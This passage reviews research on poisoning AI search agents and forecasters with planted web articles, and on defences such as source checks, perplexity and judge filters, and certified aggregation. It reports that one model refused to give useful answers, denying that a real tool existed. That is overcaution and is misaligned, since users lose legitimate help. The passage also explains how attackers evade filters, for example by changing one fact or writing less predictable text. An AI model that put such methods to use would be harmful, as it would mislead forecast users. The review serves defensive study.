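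The owner of a live system can't produce this split from its ordinary records, because the owner doesn't know which articles were planted. The nearest substitute is to rerun forecasts with individual articles removed, find the forecasts that depend heavily on one article, and score them separately by whether that article pointed toward or away from the actual outcome. If such articles point the right way no more often than chance, the forecaster is giving them too much weight, whether or not anyone planted them.

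## What has been observed in live search and research systems

Almost all the attack results so far come from frozen archives and rebuilt systems. A researcher can't alter what a commercial product's servers retrieve, so a full attack on one requires publishing false text on the web, where real readers may find it. Zhang and Stadie refused to do that, as have other teams. Each piece of evidence on products the public uses therefore covers only part of the path from a planted page to a changed probability.

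### Pages that anyone can edit

Deep-research agents run many searches on a question and write a report with citations, much as a large forecaster gathers evidence before it gives a number. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies an attacker who adds a comment to a page that already ranks well, such as a popular Reddit thread, and so doesn't have to get a new site indexed and ranked.

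Three researchers from Cornell Tech put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included restaurants, antivirus software, cancelling a cable subscription and investing in cryptocurrency. Pages from sites where users post the content made up 17% to 23% of everything the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. Some of these pages were retrieved repeatedly. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing the same kind of product. An attacker who alters such a page can reach many users without guessing how they will phrase their questions.

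To simulate the attack, the researchers placed software between each agent and Google's results. Whenever the search returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the page's snippet, the short extract shown under a search result. The added words recommended an invented business or product. The researchers then checked whether the invented name appeared in the report.

| System | User-written pages among citations | Altered page returned | Name in report, all runs | Name in report when page returned |
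|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.9% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 18.6% | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 18.9% | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 12.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The success rate in the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports, comes from the last column, which covers only runs where the search returned the altered page. Over all runs, the name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports.

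Even those figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers picked each target page from the agents' retrieval logs, whereas a real attacker would have to use ordinary searches to estimate which pages the agents would retrieve. The researchers also controlled the text of the snippet, but an attacker can't choose which words of a page Google shows there. A second test removed the snippet advantage by giving the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. With three altered pages per topic, the planted text was between 0.5% and 4% of what the agents retrieved, and the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a current model might behave differently.

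I doubt we can infer much from these rates about how far a probability would move. A report on Mexican restaurants can add one more name without dropping any others, but a forecaster has to weigh a new claim against the rest of the evidence. The measure also counts any appearance of the name, including one in a warning. The rates also varied widely by topic. When the search returned the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0% to 30%.

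For the two commercial agents, the researchers could only count citations. Of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, 623 (12%) were to user-written pages, and its answers to 19 questions cited the same video about cancelling a cable subscription. Only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) were to user-written pages. OpenAI's product may not retrieve these pages, may discard them, or may read them and cite something else. In the last case, a planted comment could still influence the answer, so the low citation rate isn't evidence of safety.

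These shares also come from topics the researchers chose because people look for community advice on them, so a question about a central bank's next decision will probably bring up fewer Reddit threads. The owner of a forecaster can check its exposure with little effort by running it on a few hundred past questions, listing the pages that recur, and seeing which of them an outsider can edit. These could easily include a Wikipedia article about an election.

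After an early version of the Cornell paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already posting text meant to manipulate AI answers, and changed their moderation practices. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then simulated such an attack on 460 questions adapted from communities of this kind, and Co-STORM named a nonexistent supplement in 10% of its reports. The moderators' accounts show that people are trying this, but not that any commercial product repeated what they posted. Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue in pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, so a live product can repeat a Reddit comment, but nobody had planted the joke for that purpose.

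### When several false pages agree

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models by replacing whole search results. They wrote 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology whose answers could include recommending a product or service. They then replaced either the first or the first three of about ten genuine Google results with false ones promoting the attacker's chosen product or service. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that product or service.

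Overall, the attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Instructions hidden in a page's code almost never worked. Averaged over the models, one page posing as an institution succeeded 14% of the time, three apparently independent sources 25%, and three sources that cited each other 37%. On Gemini 3 Flash, going from one to three agreeing sources raised success from 39% to 77%, while repeating the same page made almost no difference. Zhang and Stadie also found that varied articles work better than copies, but in their study this was because the system found at least one article more often. In this test the false pages were always in the results, so the variety must have made the claim itself more convincing.

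These rates are far lower than in Zhang and Stadie's tests, where one article reversed most of the share forecasts that opposed it on every model. The most likely reason is that a model asked to recommend antivirus software can draw on training data about established products, but its training data doesn't include last week's news. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied mostly on their training data.

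Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that users run themselves, and planted three sources that agreed on a nonexistent add-on. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten cases, although the same kind of attack had succeeded on only 2.3% of the ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the invented add-on. But when all the results were genuine, it gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons existed. Claude Sonnet 5 was similarly overcautious in Zhang and Stadie's detection test. A near-perfect score on product questions therefore doesn't show that a model will forecast safely.

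Chen and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's aim. Of the failed attacks that used three sources citing each other, 15% still moved the answer by 0.3 or more, and a partial move like that would matter in a forecast.

The software around the model can also change the result. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's default set-up, the success rate of the page posing as an institution rose from 27% to 59%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it fell from 23% to 11%. The researchers don't know which part of the set-up was responsible. An auditor has to test the product as customers use it, because results for the bare model could overstate or understate the product's vulnerability.

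All of these figures assume that the attacker has already got the false pages into the search results. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption in its 300 test cases for search agents. According to the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), the tests added one unreliable website to genuine results, and the worst-performing combination of model and system failed 90.5% of the time. False claims that are hard to verify did the most damage.

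The same survey describes an attack called Breadcrumbing, which relies on agents following up on what they read. Later searches often dilute the effect of a single planted page. The attack succeeds significantly more often if the attacker can add an entry to the results of every search and keep the story consistent across them. Such an attacker is much stronger than the one in the forecasting studies. Against the AIA Forecaster's 60 searches, the attacker would need to place up to 60 entries, although one page could supply many of them. *Security of Deep Research Agents* recommends reporting the number of entries per round of searching instead of the total, which would make tests on large and small systems easier to compare.

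Researchers disagree about how much a page's rank matters. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which uses small artificial webs of linked articles, reports that one plausible false article in the top position caused catastrophic failures. Chen and colleagues moved three false results up and down the list for Gemini 3 Flash and found that position had no significant effect, possibly because their agent received all the results at once. An agent that chooses which pages to open may stop after the first few. The forecasting evidence is closer to the finding in *The Synthetic Web*, since Lu and Zhang's forecasts moved most when a planted article ranked first.

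### Five forecasts and a fake news site

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the live test closest to forecasting as a side study in *FutureX*, a benchmark that asks AI agents about upcoming events. They put a fake news site on the real web and asked four commercial deep-research agents five questions. The questions covered the next NBA champion, second place in the New York mayoral election, the next Formula 1 champion, the date a ceasefire would break down, and the winner of an esports tournament. The site supported an unlikely answer to each question.

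The agents from OpenAI, ByteDance (Doubao) and Alibaba (Qwen) gave the site's answer all five times, even though they had also read other sources. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, never gave that answer and did not cite the site, even though the prompt pointed to it.

This is direct evidence that commercial agents on the live web can follow an unknown site on a question about the future, but the set-up favored the attacker. A new site was unlikely to appear in search results, so the researchers put its address in the question, described it as breaking news, and asked the agent to look for more. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent would find such a site on its own, and an agent may reasonably give extra weight to a source its user recommends. When an agent resisted, the researchers had a language model study the response and rewrite the site, then tried again. They report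 no runs without the link and no probabilities. Google's agent did not fail on any of the five questions, but with so few questions its true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence and treating the questions as independent.

The set-up does match one situation that the retrieval tests leave out, in which a link comes with the question. Customers paste links into their questions, and forecasting questions often come with background text that someone else wrote. An attacker who gets a link into that text doesn't need the retriever to find the linked page. An auditor could run each question with no link, with a link to a planted article and with a link to a genuine one, and compare the forecaster's probabilities.

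Google's result seems surprising because two Gemini Flash models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the three most vulnerable of the 13 models in the search-agent study. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Google's product may check the credibility of domains, perhaps with data from its search engine, and so recognize a newly registered site. Chen and colleagues supplied the results to the models through their own software, which would have bypassed any such check. The models were from different generations, though, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the protection comes from Google's product, and a company that builds a forecaster on a Gemini model with a different search service won't get it. Checking domains would also do little against a comment planted on Reddit, whose domain is old and well known.

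### False notes on a prediction market

Polymarket, a prediction market that forecasters and traders use every day, shows AI-written news timelines beside its prices, and journalists have found fabricated information in them. In August 2026, *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reported on timelines from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake each, containing more than 65,000 entries in total. One entry falsely stated that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president and linked to an Associated Press story that doesn't exist. The Associated Press confirmed that 353 web addresses credited to it did not belong to real stories.

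Most of this is ordinary error by a language model, with no attacker involved, but one entry is closer to poisoning. On May 23, Polymarket's timeline reported that the US and Iran had reached a deal, and named the Financial Times as the source. The newspaper had written only that the two countries were "edging closer" to one. The entry linked to Pravda Trump, a site in a known pro-Russian influence network. That site had misreported the newspaper's article as saying the deal was done, and according to CJR, the entry appears to have come from there. CJR also found over a thousand citations of the wider network on Polymarket, dozens of them labeled as Reuters, the Wall Street Journal or another news outlet.

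So a commercial AI pipeline picked up a false claim from a propaganda site and presented it to people betting on that question. The investigation does not show that anyone wrote the page to influence the market, or that the entry moved the price. Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and says they play no role in how markets resolve. The case is good evidence that such pages reach AI products through live search, but we can infer little from it about how they affect forecasts.

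It also shows how two safeguards can fail. A forecaster that trusts an article because it is labeled "Financial Times" would have accepted this one, so the system has to check the address the text came from. Comparing a forecast with the market price, as Cassi's system does, works best when traders have better information than the forecaster. If both have read the same false report, the price may move in the same direction as the forecast, which would shrink the gap that should trigger a review.

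## Screening passages by source and by signs of machine writing

A forecaster's owner can try to remove planted articles after the search and before the model reads them. The screens that take the least effort check where a passage came from. Others check how it reads, what it does inside the retriever or the model, or whether anyone else reports the same event.

### Lists of approved sources

A source list keeps passages from approved publishers and drops the rest. Lu and Zhang built one from the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers in their archive. It removed the effect of articles from unknown sites. With the list, five articles arguing for YES shifted the basic Qwen forecaster's probabilities by an average of −0.004, and the reversal rate fell from 74% to 14%, about the same as the rate between two clean runs.

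They then relabeled the same articles with the names of publishers on the list. The shift rose back to 0.213 and the reversal rate to 77%, so the list gave no protection against a false label.

Lu and Zhang report that the list did not reduce clean accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.248 with it and 0.250 without. But this forecaster scored much better with no news, so losing some articles was unlikely to hurt it. A good forecaster might lose more accuracy without a trade journal or a local newspaper. Frequency is also a poor guide to trustworthiness, because a content farm can easily publish more than a careful specialist outlet. An owner would do better to choose the list by hand.

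### Labels and verified origin

Whoever supplies an article can also write its publisher label. To verify where the article came from, the system therefore needs evidence that the supplier can't forge.

One option is to check the domain of each page the crawler downloads against the list. Putting Reuters's name on a page doesn't change the page's address. The system has to match the whole domain name, because an imitation site may have a similar one. If the text came through an aggregator, the system should also fetch the article again from the publisher's own site. These checks would have caught the false credits to the Financial Times and the Associated Press in Polymarket's timelines.

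A signed feed gives stronger evidence. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the article's text, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes even a single figure, the check fails. Few forecasters could rely on signatures alone, since they would lose every outlet that doesn't sign its articles.

Lu and Zhang recommend verified domains and signed feeds but tested neither. Their 77% figure applies to a system that accepts labels without checking them, and a domain check would probably have blocked the particular articles they used.

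Even a perfect check of origin doesn't establish that an article is true. A source list would probably admit the paid press-release wires that are open to an attacker, and Zhang and Stadie cite two frauds that show the problem:

- In September 2021, a fake release on the wire service GlobeNewswire announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.
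- In May 2015, someone filed a false takeover offer for Avon on EDGAR, the US securities regulator's own filing system, and Avon's shares rose 20%.

Both documents really did come from the service that carried them, so a domain check would have passed them. The system could also check whether the company named in a press release has published it on its own site. That would probably have exposed the Walmart release, but it wouldn't help with an announcement that a company is the target of a lawsuit or a hostile bid.

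User forums have a similar problem, because a planted Reddit comment has the same domain as every other Reddit comment. Dropping such sites altogether can remove a lot of material, since they supplied about a fifth of what the agents in the Cornell Tech study retrieved.

A softer approach ranks trusted sources higher without excluding the others. Tran and colleagues describe RAGRank, which adds a measure of a source's authority to its retrieval score. Zhang and Stadie suggest weighting passages by origin or by how long they have been in the index, but haven't tested this. Weighting should help most on well-covered questions, where trusted articles can push a planted one down the list. On an obscure question, there may be no trusted articles to outrank the planted one, and it will be retrieved anyway.

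### Perplexity and machine-text detectors

Source checks do nothing about false text on a trusted site, so an owner may also look for signs that a language model wrote the passage. The simplest sign is low perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

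perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A passage's perplexity is 3 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/3, and 9 if it gives every token a probability of 1/9. Language models mostly produce words to which they assign a high probability, so their own writing tends to have low perplexity.

In Lu and Zhang's tests, planted articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine ones. A perplexity filter set to wrongly remove 5% of genuine news caught every planted article when the model scoring the articles had also written them, which is the easiest case. When a different model did the scoring, the filter caught 92%.

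The filter did much worse when the writing model was set to choose less predictable words. The planted articles' median perplexity rose to 5.8, and the same threshold caught only 31% of them. The articles were just as persuasive as before. Those that got past the filter still shifted forecasts by 0.174 and reversed 67% of opposing ones.

Perplexity filters built for older attacks remove high-perplexity text, so they catch gibberish but miss fluent fabrications. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Ordinary documents scored 143. Documents containing gibberish scored 989 when the gibberish was tuned for one retriever and 5,726 when it was tuned for another. But documents that contained a copy of the question scored 119, and fluent rewrites of the attacker's text scored 74. An owner could set both an upper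 and a lower limit, but this would remove more genuine text. The owner would also have to set the limits separately for each scoring model, because scores from GPT-2 and Qwen aren't comparable.

Zhang and Stadie used a more sophisticated detector called Binoculars, which compares two models to adjust a text's perplexity for how predictable such text usually is. It placed about a third of their planted articles about shares outside the range of genuine news. It placed only four of the 230 articles drafted for prediction-market questions outside that range, so it would have missed nearly all of the articles that most resemble a competent attacker's work. A stronger model wrote the prediction-market articles and was given five genuine passages on the subject, which may explain why they blended in. The detector ran on two versions of GPT-2, so one based on newer models might catch more.

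Machine writing is also weak evidence of fabrication because honest outlets can use language models, for example to translate a report or summarize company results. Suppose a filter catches all machine-written text and wrongly removes 5% of human writing. If models draft a fifth of genuine articles, the filter removes 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 5% = 24% of genuine news. Loosening the threshold to save those articles would also let planted ones through. The filter may also wrongly flag formulaic human writing, such as daily market reports. Its errors would then fall mostly on certain kinds of news, which an average of 5% would hide.

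### A language model as judge

The system can also ask a model whether a passage is fabricated, instead of measuring how predictable the text is. Zhang and Stadie turned their detection test into a filter of this kind. Their model retrieves five passages and forecasts only from the ones it hasn't judged fabricated. Commercial products from Microsoft and NVIDIA also screen retrieved text, but they look for injected instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant material. An owner who installs one shouldn't assume that it covers false news.

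The filter removed 99.7% of invented articles and cut the reversal rate on share questions from 74% to 23%. That is close to the 20% that reversed when the system had not retrieved the article, so hardly any of the article's effect remained. On ForecastBench questions, the rate fell from 67% to 17%. The filter also eliminated the 25-point loss of accuracy on questions where the article pointed the wrong way.

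However, the filter removed 34% of genuine passages. When the researchers added a fresh genuine article, the filter removed it 47% of the time. Models can't verify events that happen after their training ends, so the filter is most likely to remove the recent news that a forecaster searches for. In 5% of cases it removed all five passages, so the model had to forecast from the question alone.

These losses affected decisions on days without an attack. The filter changed 27% of clean decisions on share questions, but simply re-running the forecaster changed 18%, so the filter accounts for only about nine percentage points. Of the clean forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% stayed large enough and kept their direction. Some of the original group would have shrunk in any second run, because the researchers had selected them for being large. The filter did not measurably reduce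 accuracy, but the forecaster was right only about half the time to begin with, so this test could hardly have detected a loss.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker reaches one question in 100, then for every 200 questions the filter prevents at most one reversal and changes about 18 extra decisions. Many of those changes may be harmless. The filter may still be worth using for an owner who faces frequent attacks or whose users make large bets on single forecasts.

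The same problem appears in the passages the filter removes. Suppose attackers wrote one passage in 1,000. The filter almost certainly removes that passage, but it also removes 34% of the other 999, or about 340. So about 340 of the 341 removed passages are genuine.

The likelihood ratio gives a way to compare screens that doesn't depend on how common planted passages are. Here it is the share of planted passages a screen flags, divided by the share of genuine ones it flags:

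| Screen | Planted text flagged | Genuine text flagged | Odds multiplied by | Planted share of flagged text, at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, default machine writing | 100% | 5% | 20 | 2% |
| Perplexity, less predictable writing | 31% | 5% | 6.2 | 0.6% |
| Model as judge, invented article | 99.7% | 34% | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| Model as judge, genuine article with one altered fact | 35% | 34% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

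The judge's flag is weak evidence that a passage is invented, but its approval is much stronger evidence that a passage is genuine. The judge passes 66% of genuine passages and only 0.3% of invented ones, so its approval divides the odds that a passage is invented by about 220. (The 0.3% is uncertain, and at 1% the factor would be 66.) This suggests using the judge to clear passages quickly and sending the flagged ones for further checks instead of deleting them. Nobody has tested that arrangement on forecasts.

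The last row of the table shows how an attacker can get past the judge. Zhang and Stadie took 46 genuine articles and changed one fact in each to favor the attacker. The filter's verdicts did not help identify the altered articles. When the hybrid system did its own searching, it found altered articles in 26% of runs and invented ones in 17%.

But an altered article is a much weaker attack. It reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, with or without the filter, and the 95% interval without the filter runs from 20% to 44%. Since 17% to 20% of forecasts reverse with no planted article, much of that 32% is noise. The filter therefore still helps, because it forces the attacker to use this weaker attack. An owner could also look for pairs of nearly identical passages that differ in one figure, and check which came from the original publisher.

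The 99.7% figure may not hold against an attacker who prepares for the filter. Zhang and Stadie did not adapt their invented articles to get past it, and an attacker who can run a similar judge could discard any drafts it flags.

### Screens inside the retriever and the model

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two screens for documents that rank highly because of a few tuned words. In the first, RAGPart, the system splits each document into fragments and computes an embedding for each fragment. It then averages the embeddings of every combination of, say, three fragments. The system searches once for each combination and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists.

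Five fragments give ten combinations of three. If the attacker has tuned the words in two fragments, only three of the ten combinations include both. If one tuned fragment has too little influence once the system averages its embedding with those of two clean ones, the document ranks highly in only three of the ten lists. If the system instead joined the fragments' text before computing the embedding, nine of the ten combinations would contain tuned words, and those words could still dominate. This protection can fail because a retriever returns several documents, and a planted one can be among them without leading most of the lists.

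RAGMask hides one short stretch of a retrieved document at a time and measures how far the document's similarity to the question falls. If the similarity falls sharply, RAGMask deletes that stretch and ranks the document again.

Both screens reduced the retrieval of planted documents across four retrievers and two question sets, one general and one financial. RAGMask lost fewer genuine results but takes more computation per query. RAGPart requires control of the index and a lot of storage. At ten combinations per article, the 17.4 million articles in Lu and Zhang's archive would require 174 million embeddings.

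Neither screen is likely to help much against a planted news article. In these tests, the attacker was trying to get irrelevant documents retrieved. Pathmanathan and colleagues say their methods can't stop a document that is about the question, such as one stating that the capital of France is Berlin. A false report of Tether's bankruptcy is such a document. Its relevance comes from the whole text, so there is no small set of suspicious words to dilute or delete.

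A third screen uses the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, after it has read the passages. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) recorded these at the last token before the model answers, and trained a separate network on activations from correct answers based on accurate text and from the attacker's answers based on planted text. The network gives each new answer the label of the most similar labeled example.

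On three sets of factual questions, the detector caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers when the attacker planted five texts per question. Its false-alarm rate was usually between 1% and 2%, but reached 7.5% for one combination of model and retriever. It did about as well when the attacker planted only one text. With a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is poisoned by 98, far more than any screen in the table. Even so, if one answer in 1,000 were poisoned, about 91% of the flagged answers would be clean.

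These results may not carry over to forecasts. The two kinds of training example differ both in whether the text was planted and in whether the answer is right, so the detector may partly be recognizing answers that conflict with the model's memory. A model has no memory of a future event. The five models tested were also small and old, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

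A company that runs an open model could test the idea on its own forecaster. It would record the model's activations when the input includes planted articles, when it includes genuine articles that move the forecast just as far, and when no article is added. If the detector can't separate the first two groups, it is detecting persuasive news in general. The detector would flag the whole forecast, so the company would still have to find the article responsible.

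### Corroboration across independent sources

All the screens so far judge a passage or an answer by itself. A corroboration rule instead discounts or ignores an event unless independent sources report it. Lu and Zhang recommend such a rule, as do Zhang and Stadie, but neither pair tested it on a forecaster. Zhang and Stadie add that nobody has measured how much genuine news it would discard.

The value of searching for a second report depends on how much coverage a genuine event would get. Suppose 1% of the reports being checked are fabricated and no other outlet repeats a fabrication. If a regulator really fined Disney $2.5 billion, there might be a 95% chance of finding a second independent report within a day. Finding none divides the odds that the story is genuine by 20, from 99:1 to about 5:1, so its probability falls from 99% to 83%. If a small supplier really won a contract, the chance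 of finding a second report might be only 30%. Finding none would then lower the probability only from 99% to 98.6%.

A fixed rule requiring two sources for every event would treat these cases alike. It would needlessly reject the supplier's contract, along with exclusives and news that is only an hour old. A better rule would depend on how surprising it is that no second source reported the event. It would also require a separate search for the event, because a list of five passages may leave out a second report.

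The independence of sources is the hardest part to check. Five planted articles from five sites look like corroboration, so a rule that requires corroboration could help the attacker unless someone verifies where the articles came from. The consistency filters that Tran and colleagues describe carry the same risk because they remove passages that disagree with the rest. Planted articles probably outnumbered genuine ones among those Lu and Zhang's forecaster kept, so such a filter might well remove the genuine ones.

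Zhang and Stadie propose counting near-duplicates as one source, which they expect would stop an attacker from publishing many copies. But their most effective sets of articles told the same invented story from different angles, and a check for similar wording could miss the connection. Tracing each article to whoever first made the claim would be more reliable.

Before installing a corroboration rule, an owner can estimate how much real evidence it would discard. The owner would sample genuine events that changed past forecasts and count how many had a second independent report by the forecast date. If 40% did not, a strict two-source rule would have excluded that 40% from the forecasts.

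## Limiting the influence of any one passage

Screening requires judging which passages are false, and models do that badly for recent news. A forecaster's owner can instead assume that some false passages will get through and limit how far any one of them can move the forecast. The usual method, isolate-then-aggregate, splits the passages into groups that don't overlap, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers with a fixed rule.

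### Separate answers and a secure combination

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for question answering, in a system called RobustRAG. If the system retrieves ten passages and puts each in its own group, the model writes ten separate answers, and a planted passage can corrupt only one of them. In an ordinary system, the model reads all ten passages together, so the planted one can affect the whole response.

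RobustRAG's simpler version combines the answers by extracting the keywords from each one and counting how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count. Counting keywords captures the overlap between "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", which a simple vote would count as different answers. The model then writes the final response from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages. If it instead read all ten answers and chose among them, the corrupted one could mislead it. In the tests on short answers, when all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two answers to be used, so a word found only in the corrupted answer was excluded.

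The second version combines the groups while the model is writing. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token separately for each group, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. A probability can't exceed 1, so a corrupted group can add at most 1 to any token's total.

### What a certificate guarantees

A defense that stops known attacks may fail against one designed to beat it. Xiang and colleagues therefore compute a certificate, a proof that an attacker who controls no more than a stated number of the retrieved passages cannot make the answer to a particular question wrong. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defense, the model, the corpus and the question, and can write anything in those passages and place them at any rank.

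The proof is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where the system can count votes. Suppose the attacker controls one of ten passages. If six of the nine genuine passages lead to answer A and three to answer B, the attacker can at most narrow the result to six to four, so A wins whatever the planted passage contains. If the genuine vote is five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so the answer cannot be certified.

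Certification takes more steps with keywords. With nine genuine answers and one corrupted one, any keyword found in at least two genuine answers is always kept, and any keyword found in none is always dropped. The attacker can control only whether keywords found in exactly one genuine answer are kept. The certification program tries every combination of those keywords, has the model write a response from each, and certifies the question only if every response is correct.

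On 100 questions about recent news from the RealtimeQA dataset, the keyword version with the small model Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. Xiang and colleagues could certify 38% of the answers against one corrupted passage out of ten. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, they certified 71%, which shows that answers a system can count are much easier to protect.

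The 38% is a lower bound on accuracy. In tests with actual attacks, the defended system's accuracy was 72% against both PoisonedRAG and a prompt injection, while the undefended system's fell to 16% and 5%, respectively. A better attack might lower accuracy on the questions without a certificate, but nobody has demonstrated one.

A certificate also has limits that are easy to overlook:

- It assumes a maximum number of corrupted passages. The share of certified answers fell as that number rose, and reached zero at five out of ten.
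- It doesn't cover errors in genuine passages. If most of the press is wrong, the system will be wrong too.
- Computing one requires clean passages and the correct answer. The 38% therefore describes a set of test questions, and an owner can't compute the same certificate for a new question.

Larger groups give each answer more evidence but leave fewer answers to outvote a corrupted one. With the token-by-token version, groups of one passage lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Groups of three removed that loss but reduced the share of certified answers. A single group of ten passages would be the same as the ordinary system and give no protection.

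### Two later designs

RobustRAG's final step discards most of what the passages contain, which hurts longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose which documents to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The main model reads that set together and answers.

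With GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG scored 76% without an attack, compared with 71% for RobustRAG and 77% for an undefended system. When an attacker used the top-ranked document for a prompt injection, ReliabilityRAG scored 70%, RobustRAG 68% and the undefended system 49%. ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG was larger on short biographies, which a model graded out of 100. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG averaged 80 and RobustRAG averaged 61.

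The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. It assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes. Even then, it gives only a high probability of excluding every planted document when there are many in total. If a planted document gets through, the main model reads it in full.

The detector's assumptions fit forecasting poorly. It can catch a passage that names the wrong mountain because genuine passages name the right one. But a report of an invented fine may not contradict any genuine coverage, and honest articles about an open question often support opposite forecasts. Favoring high-ranked documents could also help the attacker unless the search engine ranks pages by authority. Lu and Zhang's retriever ranked by relevance alone and put planted articles near the top.

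*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is faster because it avoids the separate answers. It computes an embedding for every combination of three of the eight retrieved texts, 56 in all. It then picks the combination whose embedding is closest to most of the others, averages the embeddings of its three texts, and gives the model that average. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46% to 1%, while RobustRAG cut it to 9%. RobustRAG was slightly more accurate (66% against 62%). A response with PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds instead of 27.

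The method relies on most combinations being clean. With one planted text among eight, 35 of the 56 combinations are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, and the guarantee no longer applies. The main experiments poisoned 20% of the retrieved texts, a share between those two cases.

The guarantee also limits only how far the averaged embedding can move, so it doesn't show that the answer stays correct. In the test with Mistral-7B, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the bound permits a very large change in meaning. The low attack success rates are better evidence for this defense than its proof.

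### Combining probabilities

Probabilities are much easier to combine than sentences because the system can sort them and take the middle one. Suppose nine forecasts, each from its own group of passages, are

0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35

The median is 0.18 and the mean is 0.19. An attacker who wants a higher forecast does best by taking over the lowest ones and raising them to 1:

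| Corrupted forecasts | Highest possible median | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

With up to four corrupted forecasts, the median can't go above the highest genuine forecast. With five, the attacker controls a majority and can set the median anywhere. Each forecast can move the mean by at most 1/9, or about 0.11, so the mean has no such threshold. A single corrupted forecast therefore does more damage to the mean than to the median, but five do less.

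The general rule for the median follows from counting places. Let n be an odd number of forecasts, let x(j) be the j-th lowest clean forecast, and let m = (n + 1)/2, so that x(m) is the median. If the attacker controls t forecasts and t is less than m, then

x(m − t) ≤ attacked median ≤ x(m + t)

because each corrupted forecast can shift the middle position by at most one place. For the mean, the largest possible change is t/n. Zhang and Stadie trace the idea of taking a median over partitions to work on regression, the statistical prediction of numbers, by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*.

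The rule also works in reverse, so the owner can use it on live questions without knowing the correct answer or whether there was an attack. Suppose the owner sees the nine forecasts above, and up to two of them may be corrupted. The median without an attack must then have been between 0.12 and 0.25. A user who would buy a contract only if the forecast were above 0.28 can be sure that two corrupted forecasts did not change that decision. Lu and Zhang recommend combination rules that report more uncertainty when sources disagree, and publishing this range next to the median would be one way to do that.

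The median protects well only if the forecasts near the middle are close together. If five groups give forecasts of 0.10 and four give 0.90, the median is 0.10, but one corrupted forecast can raise it to 0.90. That forecast could raise the mean by at most 0.11. An owner should therefore check the range of forecasts for each question instead of assuming the median is always safer.

All of this requires the forecasts to come from separate passages, unlike the five answers in Lu and Zhang's basic system.

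### One forecast per article

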